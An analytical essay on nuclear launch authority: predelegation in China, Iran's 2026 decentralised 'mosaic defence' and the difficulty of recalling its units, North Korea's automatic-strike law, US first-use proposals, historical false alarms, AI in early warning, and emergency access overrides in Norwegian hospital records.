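A war with the United States over Taiwan would test the system far more severely than peacetime does. The Pentagon believes that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat gravely threatened the party's survival. But leaders who would consider ordering first use would not necessarily let commanders make that decision. Any argument that they would predelegate authority in such a war has to start from the damage that conventional fighting could do to communications.

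Some of that damage could be accidental. Chinese attack submarines and missile submarines may rely on the same two radio stations, one in Shaanxi and one in Henan, so American forces trying to cut off the attack submarines could also isolate the missile submarines. The DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and crews can reportedly swap them in the field. Strikes on conventional DF-26 units might destroy nuclear ones or the communication links to them. If Chinese leaders saw that they were steadily losing contact with their nuclear forces, they might give commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons while they still could.

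Cheng thinks Xi would be hesitant to predelegate. Xi has concentrated power in himself, and the repeated purges suggest that he doubts the army's reliability. War would give him more reason to keep control, because one officer's nuclear strike could escalate a limited conflict into one that destroys Chinese cities. The land-based force also needs predelegation less than the argument above implies. The new silo fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, headquarters can bypass a destroyed base, and Cunningham found that nuclear and conventional units increasingly use separate command networks.

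The case against predelegation seems stronger for land-based missiles than for submarines. Xi could move warheads to the missile brigades and raise the alert without giving up the final decision to launch, although he would be relying more on locks and obedience. If submarines sail with warheads, someone must decide beforehand what a captain may do if the radio stations are destroyed. Keeping the submarines near the coast, under the protection of other Chinese forces, would make a loss of contact less likely, and analysts expect China to do so at least until it has quieter boats.

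## Iran and North Korea: authority to fire after the leadership is killed

Unlike China, Iran let local commanders fire without waiting for orders from the capital, and in 2026 it had to fight that way after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader. Iran used conventional missiles and drones, but the war is a rare example of predelegation in use. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and its law specifies what should happen to them if an enemy attacks its command system.

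### Iran's mosaic defence

Iranian planners learned from the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Saddam Hussein's highly centralised army collapsed in about 26 days. In 2005 Mohammad Ali Jafari, a general in the Revolutionary Guards, oversaw the design of a "mosaic defence" that could survive the loss of the capital. The Guards, who control Iran's ballistic missiles, later reorganised into 31 provincial commands, each with its own intelligence staff, supplies, missiles and drones. Mohan (2026), in *Mosaic Defence*, writes that these commands could act on general instructions issued in advance, and that every senior post had several successors already chosen. Mohan found no strong public evidence that Iran had rehearsed the whole system before it had to use it.

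Accounts differ on when local commanders gained the authority to fire. Harisi, in *Iran's President says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks*, describes a doctrine that lets them make their own decisions once an attack has disrupted the central leadership. But FDD Action, an American advocacy group, says in its *Secure Line Readout* (2026) that Iran gave its provincial missile bases "use or lose" launch authority before the war. Senior sources quoted by The Truth International also said that the Guards had passed authority two or three ranks down before the first strikes. The timing matters because authority that begins when contact fails can lapse when contact returns, as Eisenhower's did, while authority that commanders already hold lasts until someone cancels it.

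The strikes began on 28 February 2026, two days after Omani mediators brought American and Iranian negotiators together in Geneva. Davenport's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that they killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and top military leaders. Iran fired back at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. By the second day it had also hit Oman, and Ada Derana's *Iran FM* (2026) names the port of Duqm among the places struck.

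On 1 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, excused an attack on Oman, a friendly country, by telling Al Jazeera that "what happened in Oman was not our choice". He said the military units were "in fact independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance, according to Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026). The same day he used the doctrine behind this independence to warn Iran's enemies, writing online that "Decentralized Mosaic Defense" would let Iran decide when and how the war ended, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026).

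### The order to stop

President Masoud Pezeshkian tried to restrain the armed forces on 7 March. He belonged to a three-man council that was leading Iran until clerics chose a new supreme leader. In a televised message, he apologised to neighbouring countries and said the council had decided the day before to stop attacking them and had told the armed forces.

The attacks went on. Sirens sounded in Bahrain, and Saudi Arabia said it had destroyed drones heading for its Shaybah oil field and a ballistic missile fired at an air base that hosts American forces. Hours after the apology, debris from an interception killed a driver in the United Arab Emirates.

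It is hard to tell whether any unit disobeyed, partly because the order had an exception. In Harisi's account, forces could still attack a neighbour if someone used its territory to attack Iran. The Gulf states said they would not allow this, but some American strikes came from bases in the region, so a commander could have decided that the exception already applied. Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy (2026), in *Iran sends conflicting signals on war*, describe a narrower exception that applied only if the neighbouring country itself attacked.

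Other leaders also contradicted the president. Gholam Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, the head of the judiciary and another member of the council, wrote that "intense attacks on these targets will continue". Parliament's speaker, a former Guards general, said that the Gulf countries would have no peace while they hosted American bases. Late that evening Ali Larijani, a senior security official, insisted that Iran's leaders had no disagreements. Gambrell and colleagues point out that the Guards had answered only to Khamenei, so they may not have accepted the council's authority over them.

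### Beyond recall, or a convenient excuse

The strikes may have cut the units off, so that Tehran could not stop them, or Tehran may have been in control throughout and used "independent units" as an excuse for the neighbours. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* argues for the second explanation. Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones toward the Emirates on the first day and attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours, which does not look like the work of disorganised units.

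Iran's fire on the first day is good evidence that it had planned its response, but doesn't show that anyone in Tehran was still directing it. Davidson (2026), in *An Early Military Analysis of the Iran Operation*, infers from the speed of the response that Iran had target lists ready. If 31 commands hold parts of the same plan and all see the war begin, they can fire a coordinated salvo without communicating with one another or the capital.

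Middle East Forum also points out that the Guards had lost more commanders and bases by 7 March. It argues that if Tehran could order a halt then, it must have had control at the start, when its forces were in better shape. But a week is long enough to send messengers or repair some links, which weakens this argument. In the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026), Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, suggested that missile crews might be using field telephones, messengers or a military fibre-optic system.

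In the same interview, Araghchi said that the government had already told the armed forces to "be careful about the targets they choose". This suggests that the units were not completely isolated, since by the second day the government thought it could get a message to at least some of them. The remark also implies that the units were choosing targets themselves.

The attack on Oman is the best evidence that some units were acting alone. Tehran had little to gain from hitting its own mediator, or from the missiles fired at Turkey, a NATO member, on 4 March. But these were also the attacks for which Iran most needed an excuse, so Araghchi's explanation is not enough to prove that units acted alone. Most likely, the leadership planned the opening attacks on the Gulf states in advance, and local commanders then made some choices it did not want.

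A ceasefire in April tested Iran's control of its forces again. By then Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father as supreme leader, so the Guards had less reason to question where an order came from. He told all units to stop firing, according to India TV (2026). But Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and the Emirates reported attacks through the morning of 8 April, after the ceasefire had officially begun. The Soufan Center, in *An Already Tenuous Ceasefire in Iran Hovers on the Verge of Collapse* (2026), could not tell whether the cause was decentralised command or groups within the Guards that opposed the deal. ACLED, which records armed conflicts, describes the attacks in its *Middle East Overview* (2026) as a response to the bombing of an Iranian oil refinery, which would make them deliberate retaliation.

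Around the same time, Iran made its largest coordinated attack of the war on oil infrastructure, hitting several points in Saudi Arabia's network and cutting production by 600,000 barrels a day, according to ACLED. That suggests central direction in April, but it is much weaker evidence of central direction on 1 March, because Iran had since had more than five weeks to rebuild its communications.

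Bilar (2026) simulated the Guards' missile units under three assumptions: commanders were still actively directing them, the units were carrying out a preset programme, or a mixture of the two. Across 1,350 runs, launch rates differed too little to tell the three apart, so counting launches will not settle which was happening. The only reliable sign was how often units attacked new targets instead of planned ones, and this is not yet known from public sources. Even this would be better for telling whether units were following a commander or a fixed plan than whether their orders came from Tehran or a provincial headquarters, because each province had its own intelligence staff.

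Better evidence would come from inside Iran or from intercepted messages. The general instructions would show whether Duqm was on a target list, and message records would show which units received the halt order and when. The pattern of launches after the order could also help. If broken communication links delayed the order, firing should have stopped province by province as word arrived. A sudden stop everywhere would suggest that Tehran had been in control, and continued firing by units that had acknowledged the order would point to disobedience.

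### The recall problem

Iran's experience, on either reading, shows a weakness in any authority that passes down when contact fails. Cancelling that authority requires a message, which has to travel over the same links whose failure activated it.

The halt order also has to reach every command. Suppose each of the 31 commands has a 90% chance of receiving it on the day Tehran sends it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them receive it is 0.9^31, or about 4%, and on average about three will not. Even if each has a 99% chance, the chance of reaching them all is only about 73%. Shared cables or relay stations would change these odds, but one command that keeps firing may be enough to end a ceasefire.

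Recall is far easier when communications work. When the April ceasefire was announced, at least one American B-52 bomber returned to its base in England with its weapons still under its wings. The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* describes this as a sign that the United States had called off some strikes.

Commanders may doubt an order to stop even if it reaches them. If their instructions assume that the enemy has broken the chain of command, they have good reason to suspect that the order is forged. They will be more suspicious if it comes from somebody new, as it nearly always will after a decapitation strike. Iran's council faced this problem in addition to any broken communication links, and its members' public disagreement gave commanders another reason to carry on.

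A government can avoid sending the message by giving the authority an expiry date. A commander who may fire for only 48 hours without fresh orders will stop even if no order to stop arrives. But an enemy can then disarm the force by keeping it cut off for two days, which mosaic defence was supposed to prevent.

The doctrine kept Iran fighting. Mohan reports that launches continued after the Guards lost their commander-in-chief, though coordinated salvos gave way to sporadic fire. But the doctrine did not deter the strikes, even though Western analysts had written about it publicly for more than a decade. A nuclear version might deter better because retaliation would be so much worse. It would also make the recall problem far more serious, since Iran could apologise for Duqm but an apology would not be enough after a nuclear strike.

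### What North Korea's laws say

North Korea passed a law on 8 September 2022 that gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over its nuclear weapons. The law also says that if a hostile attack endangers the command system for the country's nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (Stimson Center, 38 North, 2022), by the American defence researchers Paul Bernstein and Shane Smith, quotes both provisions.

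An attack that endangered the command system would trigger the clause even if Kim were alive and able to give orders. His death alone, for example from a heart attack, would not trigger it.

North Korea's parliament revised the constitution on 23 March 2026. The new Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim. He "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization" (translation from Institute for the Study of War, *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture*, 2026). South Korea released the text in May, and North Korea published it in November, confirming the changes already reported (Reddy, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*, 2026).

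Many news reports in May confused North Korea's constitution with its nuclear law. Sinkewicz (2026), in *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, repeated a claim from The Telegraph that the constitution now required retaliation if an enemy assassinated Kim, and ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026) made the same mistake. Article 89 of the constitution allows Kim to delegate but does not order a strike. The Week's *'Terrified' Kim Jong-un ensures nuclear launch if he is killed by enemy* (2026) correctly placed the automatic clause in Article 3 of the nuclear law but presented it as a revision made in March. The clause was three and a half years old by then, and The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* had quoted it in the week the law passed.

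Some of these reports also said that Khamenei's death prompted the change, but his death cannot explain a clause from 2022. It could have influenced Article 89, which parliament adopted 23 days after the strikes on Iran began, but 38 North's *Quick Take* says the new constitution probably combines amendments from several sessions since 2021.

Specialists disagree about whether Article 89 changed anything in practice. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. The *Quick Take* argues that the article very probably made public an arrangement that had existed for years and was already in the 2022 law. The Institute's reading fits the wording better, because the 2022 clause orders a planned strike without giving anyone the power to decide. The *Quick Take* may still be right about the secret war plans.

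Article 89 permits Kim to delegate his authority but does not transfer it to anyone if he dies before doing so. It also does not specify what conditions he must attach, how many members of the command organisation must agree, or when the authority returns to him.

### Why "automatic" need not mean a machine

In law, "automatic" often means only that nobody has to make a further decision. A driving licence may expire automatically, though a clerk still has to update the register. Similarly, an automatic nuclear strike can be one that officers must carry out without deciding whether to.

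Bernstein and Smith think this is roughly what the 2022 law means. The wording resembles popular accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system, but the law also provides for a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make the decision and carry it out. They expect Kim to prepare an order in advance for particular units to fire particular weapons at assigned targets. People would still have to recognise the attack, pass on the order and launch the missiles.

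They had earlier worked out five ways in which North Korea could keep its weapons usable without Kim:

| Model | What would happen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Officers carry out an order Kim prepared earlier | Little flexibility, and a strong incentive to attack Kim first |
| Devolution | A named successor takes command | The successor could become a rival, or decide not to retaliate |
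| Delegation | Kim orders a strike and commanders settle the details | He may give the order too early or too late |
| Predelegation | Commanders may fire if they lose contact with Kim | They may misjudge what is happening |
| Hybrid | Some short-range units receive advance authority, while Kim keeps control of long-range missiles | The same misjudgement, but in fewer units |

The automatic model suits a ruler who distrusts his generals, because they have to obey but not use their own judgement. Kim has replaced his senior officers far more often than his father or grandfather did. He could also store warheads and missiles separately and bring them together only in a crisis. The automatic strike would then work only if he had seen the attack coming, since a surprise strike could kill him while the weapons were still in storage.

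Somebody would also have to decide that the command system was in danger, and the clause does not say who. If the same officer makes that judgement and sends out the prepared order, one person can start a nuclear war, however strictly Kim normally controls the weapons. That officer might know only that the telephones had stopped working. The risk of accident or miscalculation is one of the main criticisms in *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific arms-control specialists.

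### What publishing the threat is meant to do

The threat is aimed mainly at South Korea, whose "Kill Chain" plan calls for striking North Korea's missiles and command system if an attack seems imminent. A related plan threatens the leadership with massive retaliation. Both plans are more attractive if killing Kim would leave his nuclear forces without orders. By publishing the clause, North Korea warns its enemies that killing him would trigger the strike they want to prevent.

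The word "automatic" makes this threat more believable in one respect. An enemy might attack in the hope that a surviving successor would rather negotiate than retaliate. If the order leaves the successor no choice, the enemy can't count on that, at least on paper. But the successor also loses the chance to end the war before it becomes nuclear.

Outsiders cannot check whether the arrangement would work, but it may deter an attack even if it would not. A planner in Seoul who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of nuclear retaliation may be deterred even if the real chance is much lower. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026), North Korea had an estimated 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026, so a few surviving units could do enormous damage. Bernstein and Smith are less confident, because the clause may not discourage an attack on Kim if an enemy doubts that the order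 would get through. Kim, knowing this, may feel pressure to use his weapons early.

The law allows him to do so, because it also permits a nuclear strike before an expected attack on the leadership has begun. The vague trigger for the automatic strike adds to the danger. South Korea could bomb a headquarters to stop conventional missiles, without knowing that it also handled nuclear orders, and North Korean officers could conclude that the conditions for the automatic strike had been met.

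## Attack warnings as the ground for skipping consultation

North Korea's law does not specify who would decide that an attack had begun. In the United States, the first evidence would come from satellites and radars, and the president might have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. Several proposals would require presidents to share the decision to use nuclear weapons, except when the country is under attack. A president who believed a false warning could therefore decide alone when a second opinion was most needed.

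### How an American president would order a launch

The president alone can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officers can advise the president, but the president does not need their agreement, and neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. The authority comes from the president's role as commander in chief. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) also traces it to statutes, including one that lets the president direct civilian agencies to deliver nuclear weapons to the military.

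If the warning system detected a possible attack, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. The president joins an emergency call, on which the defense secretary, the head of the Joint Chiefs and other senior officers describe the attack and explain the options.
2. The president chooses a prepared war plan from the "football", a case carried by a military aide who is always close by, or asks Strategic Command for another plan if there is time.
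3. The president proves his or her identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit".
4. The president sends the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which prepares the weapons for launch.

Two-person rules apply only to carrying out a president's launch order. The officers in a missile silo check that the order is genuine and turn their keys together, but they have no say in whether the president was right to give it. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that even he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. His job would have been to help authenticate a launch order and make sure the president understood its implications.

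Officers may refuse an illegal order. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said he would tell the president if an order was illegal and expected the president to ask what would be legal, as Insinna (2017) reported in *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*. The Congressional Research Service also thinks legal doubts would more often change an order than stop it. Raising such doubts might restrain a reckless president, but only if there is time to discuss them.

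Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines close to the coast might take half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness", not debate. But the deadline matters only if the president wants to fire before the warheads land. Bombers can leave their bases early and submarines might survive the attack, so the president could wait.

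### Proposals for a second approval

In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) proposed that two more officials certify any order for the first use of nuclear weapons. They wanted to keep the military from simply obeying a president who ordered a strike without proper thought, and to keep officers from damaging civilian control by refusing an order they considered irrational. Certification would give officers a legal basis for refusing an uncertified order and would make a forged order harder to pass off as real.

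Members of Congress have proposed other checks. A Senate bill, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would require a declaration of war. A House bill, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, would require the defense secretary to certify the president's decision to congressional leaders. All three proposals exempt a response to an attack:

| Proposal | Approval needed to use nuclear weapons first | What removes the requirement |
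|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | The defense secretary certifies that the order is valid, and the attorney general that it is legal | "Conditions of enemy attack" |
| Senate bill | Congress declares war and expressly authorizes the strike | The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs confirm that a nuclear strike has occurred |
| House bill | The defense secretary certifies that the decision is valid and legal | A declared war, a nuclear explosion on American or allied territory, or the detection of a missile heading there |

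The exemptions are understandable because even people who want to limit the president's authority agree that a nuclear attack would leave no time to consult Congress. But the three take effect at different points. As worded, the Senate bill's exemption applies only after a strike has happened, so firing on a warning alone would apparently still count as first use and need a vote in Congress.

The House bill's exemption applies much earlier. A single missile is enough to trigger it, even if the missile is not nuclear and is heading for an ally. Under the bill's definition, detecting the missiles that Iran fired at Turkey in March 2026 could have removed the need for certification. Because the text does not require the strike to be a response to the missile, this could have applied even to a nuclear strike on a country other than Iran.

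Betts and Waxman's rule normally requires the president and the two certifying officials to agree, but during an attack it requires only the president's decision. Anyone who wanted to exploit this exemption would have to deceive the people who run the warning system, though a false alarm would trigger the exemption without any deception.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars to track the missile. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and a backup in Maryland. If something looked threatening, duty officers held a conference call. More senior people joined a second-level call, the threat assessment conference, and the president joined only the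 third-level call.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted 147 detections in 18 months that officers had to evaluate as possible threats to North America. Four led to a threat assessment conference, and none reached the third level of conference.

One of the four occurred on 9 November 1979, when screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Simulated data had entered the live warning computers, and the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ruling out an attack took at least eight minutes, judging from the National Security Archive's account. Some officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and staff at the radar sites said they saw no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A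 Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

The usual explanation is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. But after months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, NORAD's commander wrote that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. The Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test site to keep test data out of the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

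A week after the alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that officials were complacent about them. He had also noticed that the procedure did not provide for notifying the secretary of state of an all-out attack (National Security Archive), so consultation could have failed because nobody had planned to call the secretary.

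The alarms of June 1980 came from a computer chip that cost 47 cents. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced together the events of 3 June from official accounts that do not entirely agree:

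| Minutes after the first false reading | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
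| 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 24 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The officers had good reasons to doubt the displays. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. At one point a display listed 220 missiles as already landed. NORAD's screens never showed the false data because information reached them by another route. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that duty officers had realised from the start that it was probably a false alarm.

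It still took more than half an hour to end the alert. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon officer called the larger conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous. The timeline supports him, since NORAD had twice reported that nothing was happening and an aircraft took off because of the conference. He blames checklists based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, which gave operators no way to record that they did not trust the machine.

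On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false missile warnings came back. Although the fault was by then well known, Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines a second time and took 17 minutes to end the alert.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and starting engines was a reversible precaution. They seem right about the danger of a launch. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real warning.

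The senators also recommended that the people who decide whether an attack is happening remain separate from those who respond to it, so that nobody who gains power from that decision would make it. Strategic Air Command made a smaller change. Its duty officer previously had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, in most conditions, first had to compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors.

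It is unclear how close any of these warnings came to reaching Carter. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, was reportedly about to telephone him when a warning turned out to be false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes that warning to a computer test, which fits November 1979, but Podvig links the episode to 3 June 1980.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

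On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several missile launches from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' command centre, decided the alarm was false. In the popular story, he prevented a nuclear war by keeping the warning to himself. Getto (2026) repeats this version in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, writing that Petrov did not report the alert up the chain of command.

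Petrov did report the alarm, as Podvig explains. A computer had already sent it automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov told the next command centre that he believed it was false. His crew had found nothing wrong with the equipment, but the satellite's visual image did not confirm a launch. Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the Americans would not begin with only a few missiles, and that the new system was unreliable. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

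Podvig thinks that other officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false even without Petrov. They also had more time than the popular story suggests, because Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch. Podvig does not say how long the General Staff took to dismiss the alarm, but he found no evidence that the staff considered acting on it.

The alarm of 25 January 1995 involved a real rocket, which Norway had launched to study the upper atmosphere and a Russian radar had detected. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much larger than any launched from that site before. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear suitcase to confer with military leaders.

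Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source confirmed that anyone had activated the suitcases. There is also some evidence that Yeltsin only saw his suitcase demonstrated the day after the launch. If so, the best-known detail of the incident is false, and it is uncertain who dismissed the alarm and when, or whether the alarm ever reached anyone who could order a launch.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

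A sensor that rarely makes mistakes can still produce alarms that are nearly always false, because real attacks are even rarer. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, and a sensor detects every attack but gives a false alarm once every thousand days. Over a million days, it would produce about one real alarm and 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.1% of alarms would be real.

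A second sensor with the same error rate helps greatly if the two fail independently. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. That is as rare as an attack, so about half of double alarms would be real. If both sensors had to report within the same ten-minute period, false double alarms would be 144 times rarer.

The benefit disappears if the same fault can affect both sensors:

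| Evidence of an attack | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors, same day | 50% |
| Two independent sensors, same ten minutes | 99.3% |
| The same, but one false alarm in 100 has a cause that sets off both | 9% |
| The same, but every false alarm sets off both | 0.1% |

These rates are invented, and the false-alarm rate may be generous. There were four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about one every 137 days. The first, on 3 October 1979, came after one of three West Coast radars reported that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo by a White House aide, noted that the radar had reported this "with high confidence". The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

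Shared faults were also a problem. Test data can imitate a whole attack, so computers that process data from every sensor may show a consistent picture of an attack that is not happening. In a similar accident on 13 January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran its combat computer in training mode during a demonstration for a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The resulting alarm of a missile attack from China reached every higher command centre. According to Podvig, officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

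In June 1980 the sensors worked properly, but the equipment that passed on their results was faulty. An officer who sees only a combined figure gains little from having two independent sensors. Strategic Air Command could check reports of submarine-launched missiles against direct data from satellites and a radar, but the radars that tracked land-based missiles sent their data only to NORAD.

A second sensor would not have prevented the alarm in 1995 either, because it would have detected the same real rocket, and the operators needed to know what the rocket was for.

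The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack already was. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, an alarm from a single sensor would be real about half the time, even though the sensor would be no more accurate. Petrov reasoned soundly that a surprise attack was unlikely, but in a worse crisis the same reasoning could lead an officer to believe a false alarm.

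Odom argued in 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify launching missiles before an attack landed, and that those missiles would hit empty Soviet silos (National Security Archive). Supporters of keeping the option reply that it strengthens deterrence, that a president can always choose to wait, and that a president would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. The June 1980 record partly supports them, because the officers did not believe the displays. But in November 1979 the false data looked like a real attack, and a president who had already decided to fire on warning would have had little time to learn that the data were false.

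### Artificial intelligence in early warning

The United States is replacing many parts of its nuclear command network, which by some estimates contains 250 separate systems (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). This has raised the question of how much of the warning process artificial intelligence should handle.

Governments have mostly made promises about the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans should control nuclear launches, but the statement is not binding. In February 2026, a senior American defense official said Pentagon policy was still to keep a "human in the loop" on decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Nuclear command and control*. Neither commitment clearly covers the warning that would lead to such a decision.

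Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include early warning. The State Department put similar language in a draft declaration on military AI but, as Shanahan points out, left it out of the final version.

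In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than human analysts, compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and recognise when a sensor is faulty. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. If such tools work, officers could dismiss a false alarm sooner and leaders would have longer to think.

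Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, worries that AI will give leaders false confidence instead. People under stress tend to trust machines too much, and an error in one program can spread through others that rely on it. Leaders may not know that AI helped produce an intelligence assessment, so he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems almost certain.

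The four alarms suggest that AI would help more with some failures than with others. Software could have spotted the erratic numbers of June 1980, but the officers noticed them within minutes, and most of the delay came from their procedures. The simulated attack data of November 1979 would be harder to catch. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to rely partly on simulations, and a program trained on them might well mistake another simulation for a real attack. In 1983 an automated assessment caused the error, and a person corrected it by looking at the picture. In 1995 even an excellent program would have needed access to Norway's notice.

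Podvig imagines an assessment from a sophisticated AI system in place of the displays of 1980. An officer who doubted the numbers on those displays could call NORAD, where the staff could see that no sensor had detected anything. With the AI system, that call might not resolve the doubt if NORAD's staff did not know how the system had reached its conclusion.

Leaders may not use the time saved by faster analysis to deliberate. General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would remain subordinate to humans. If software confirmed an attack three minutes sooner, the president could use those minutes to ask questions, but advisers could instead press for a decision three minutes earlier.

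The House bill's exemption applies when early warning systems "have detected" a missile launch, and the text does not require a person to confirm the detection. An incorrect classification by an AI program could therefore remove the need for certification, although the president would still have to order the strike. Congress could instead require the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to confirm that satellites and radars had separately detected the attack. Both officials should already be on the emergency call, so this need not add much delay.

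## Emergencies declared by the person who gains the power

An emergency bypass can also open when someone declares an emergency, without any sensor reporting an attack. Often the person who declares it also gains the power, so an abuser does not have to persuade or deceive anyone else. The best data on how people use such a rule come from hospitals, whose computers log every use.

### Opening hospital records by stating a reason

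Hospital staff in Norway can automatically read the records of patients in their care. To read another patient's record, many only have to state a reason, and no colleague has to approve the access. Some hospitals also have a separate emergency route, which covers more records and often takes extra steps, such as entering a password again. Most safety-critical systems deny access in cases of doubt, but hospitals allow it because a delay could harm the patient.

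*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on these exceptions. It found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions, and that the log was too large to audit.

Hystad's *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014) gives figures from Rostad's later doctoral thesis, which covered eight hospitals in central Norway for one month. Staff opened records by stating a reason 54,096 times, or 17% of all openings, but used the emergency route only 67 times. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) cites a Norwegian study, possibly of the same logs, in which about 45% of users had authorized themselves in this way and had opened about half of 100,000 records.

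Hystad also obtained the log of a hospital trust in southern Norway for August and September 2013:

| Reason for the exception | Openings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control and quality assurance | 10,031 | 29.9% |
| Enquiry from someone treating the patient | 6,733 | 20.1% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14.4% |
| Documents for authorities, courts and insurers | 4,375 | 13.0% |
| All other non-emergency reasons | 7,414 | 22.1% |
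| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |

Secretaries used the exceptions about 20 times each in those two months, and senior doctors fewer than eight times. Most of these uses were probably honest, since the ordinary rules were based on the hospital's departments, but patients and paperwork moved between them. Because staff used the exceptions heavily and found them cumbersome, the trust gave them wider ordinary access than it had planned.

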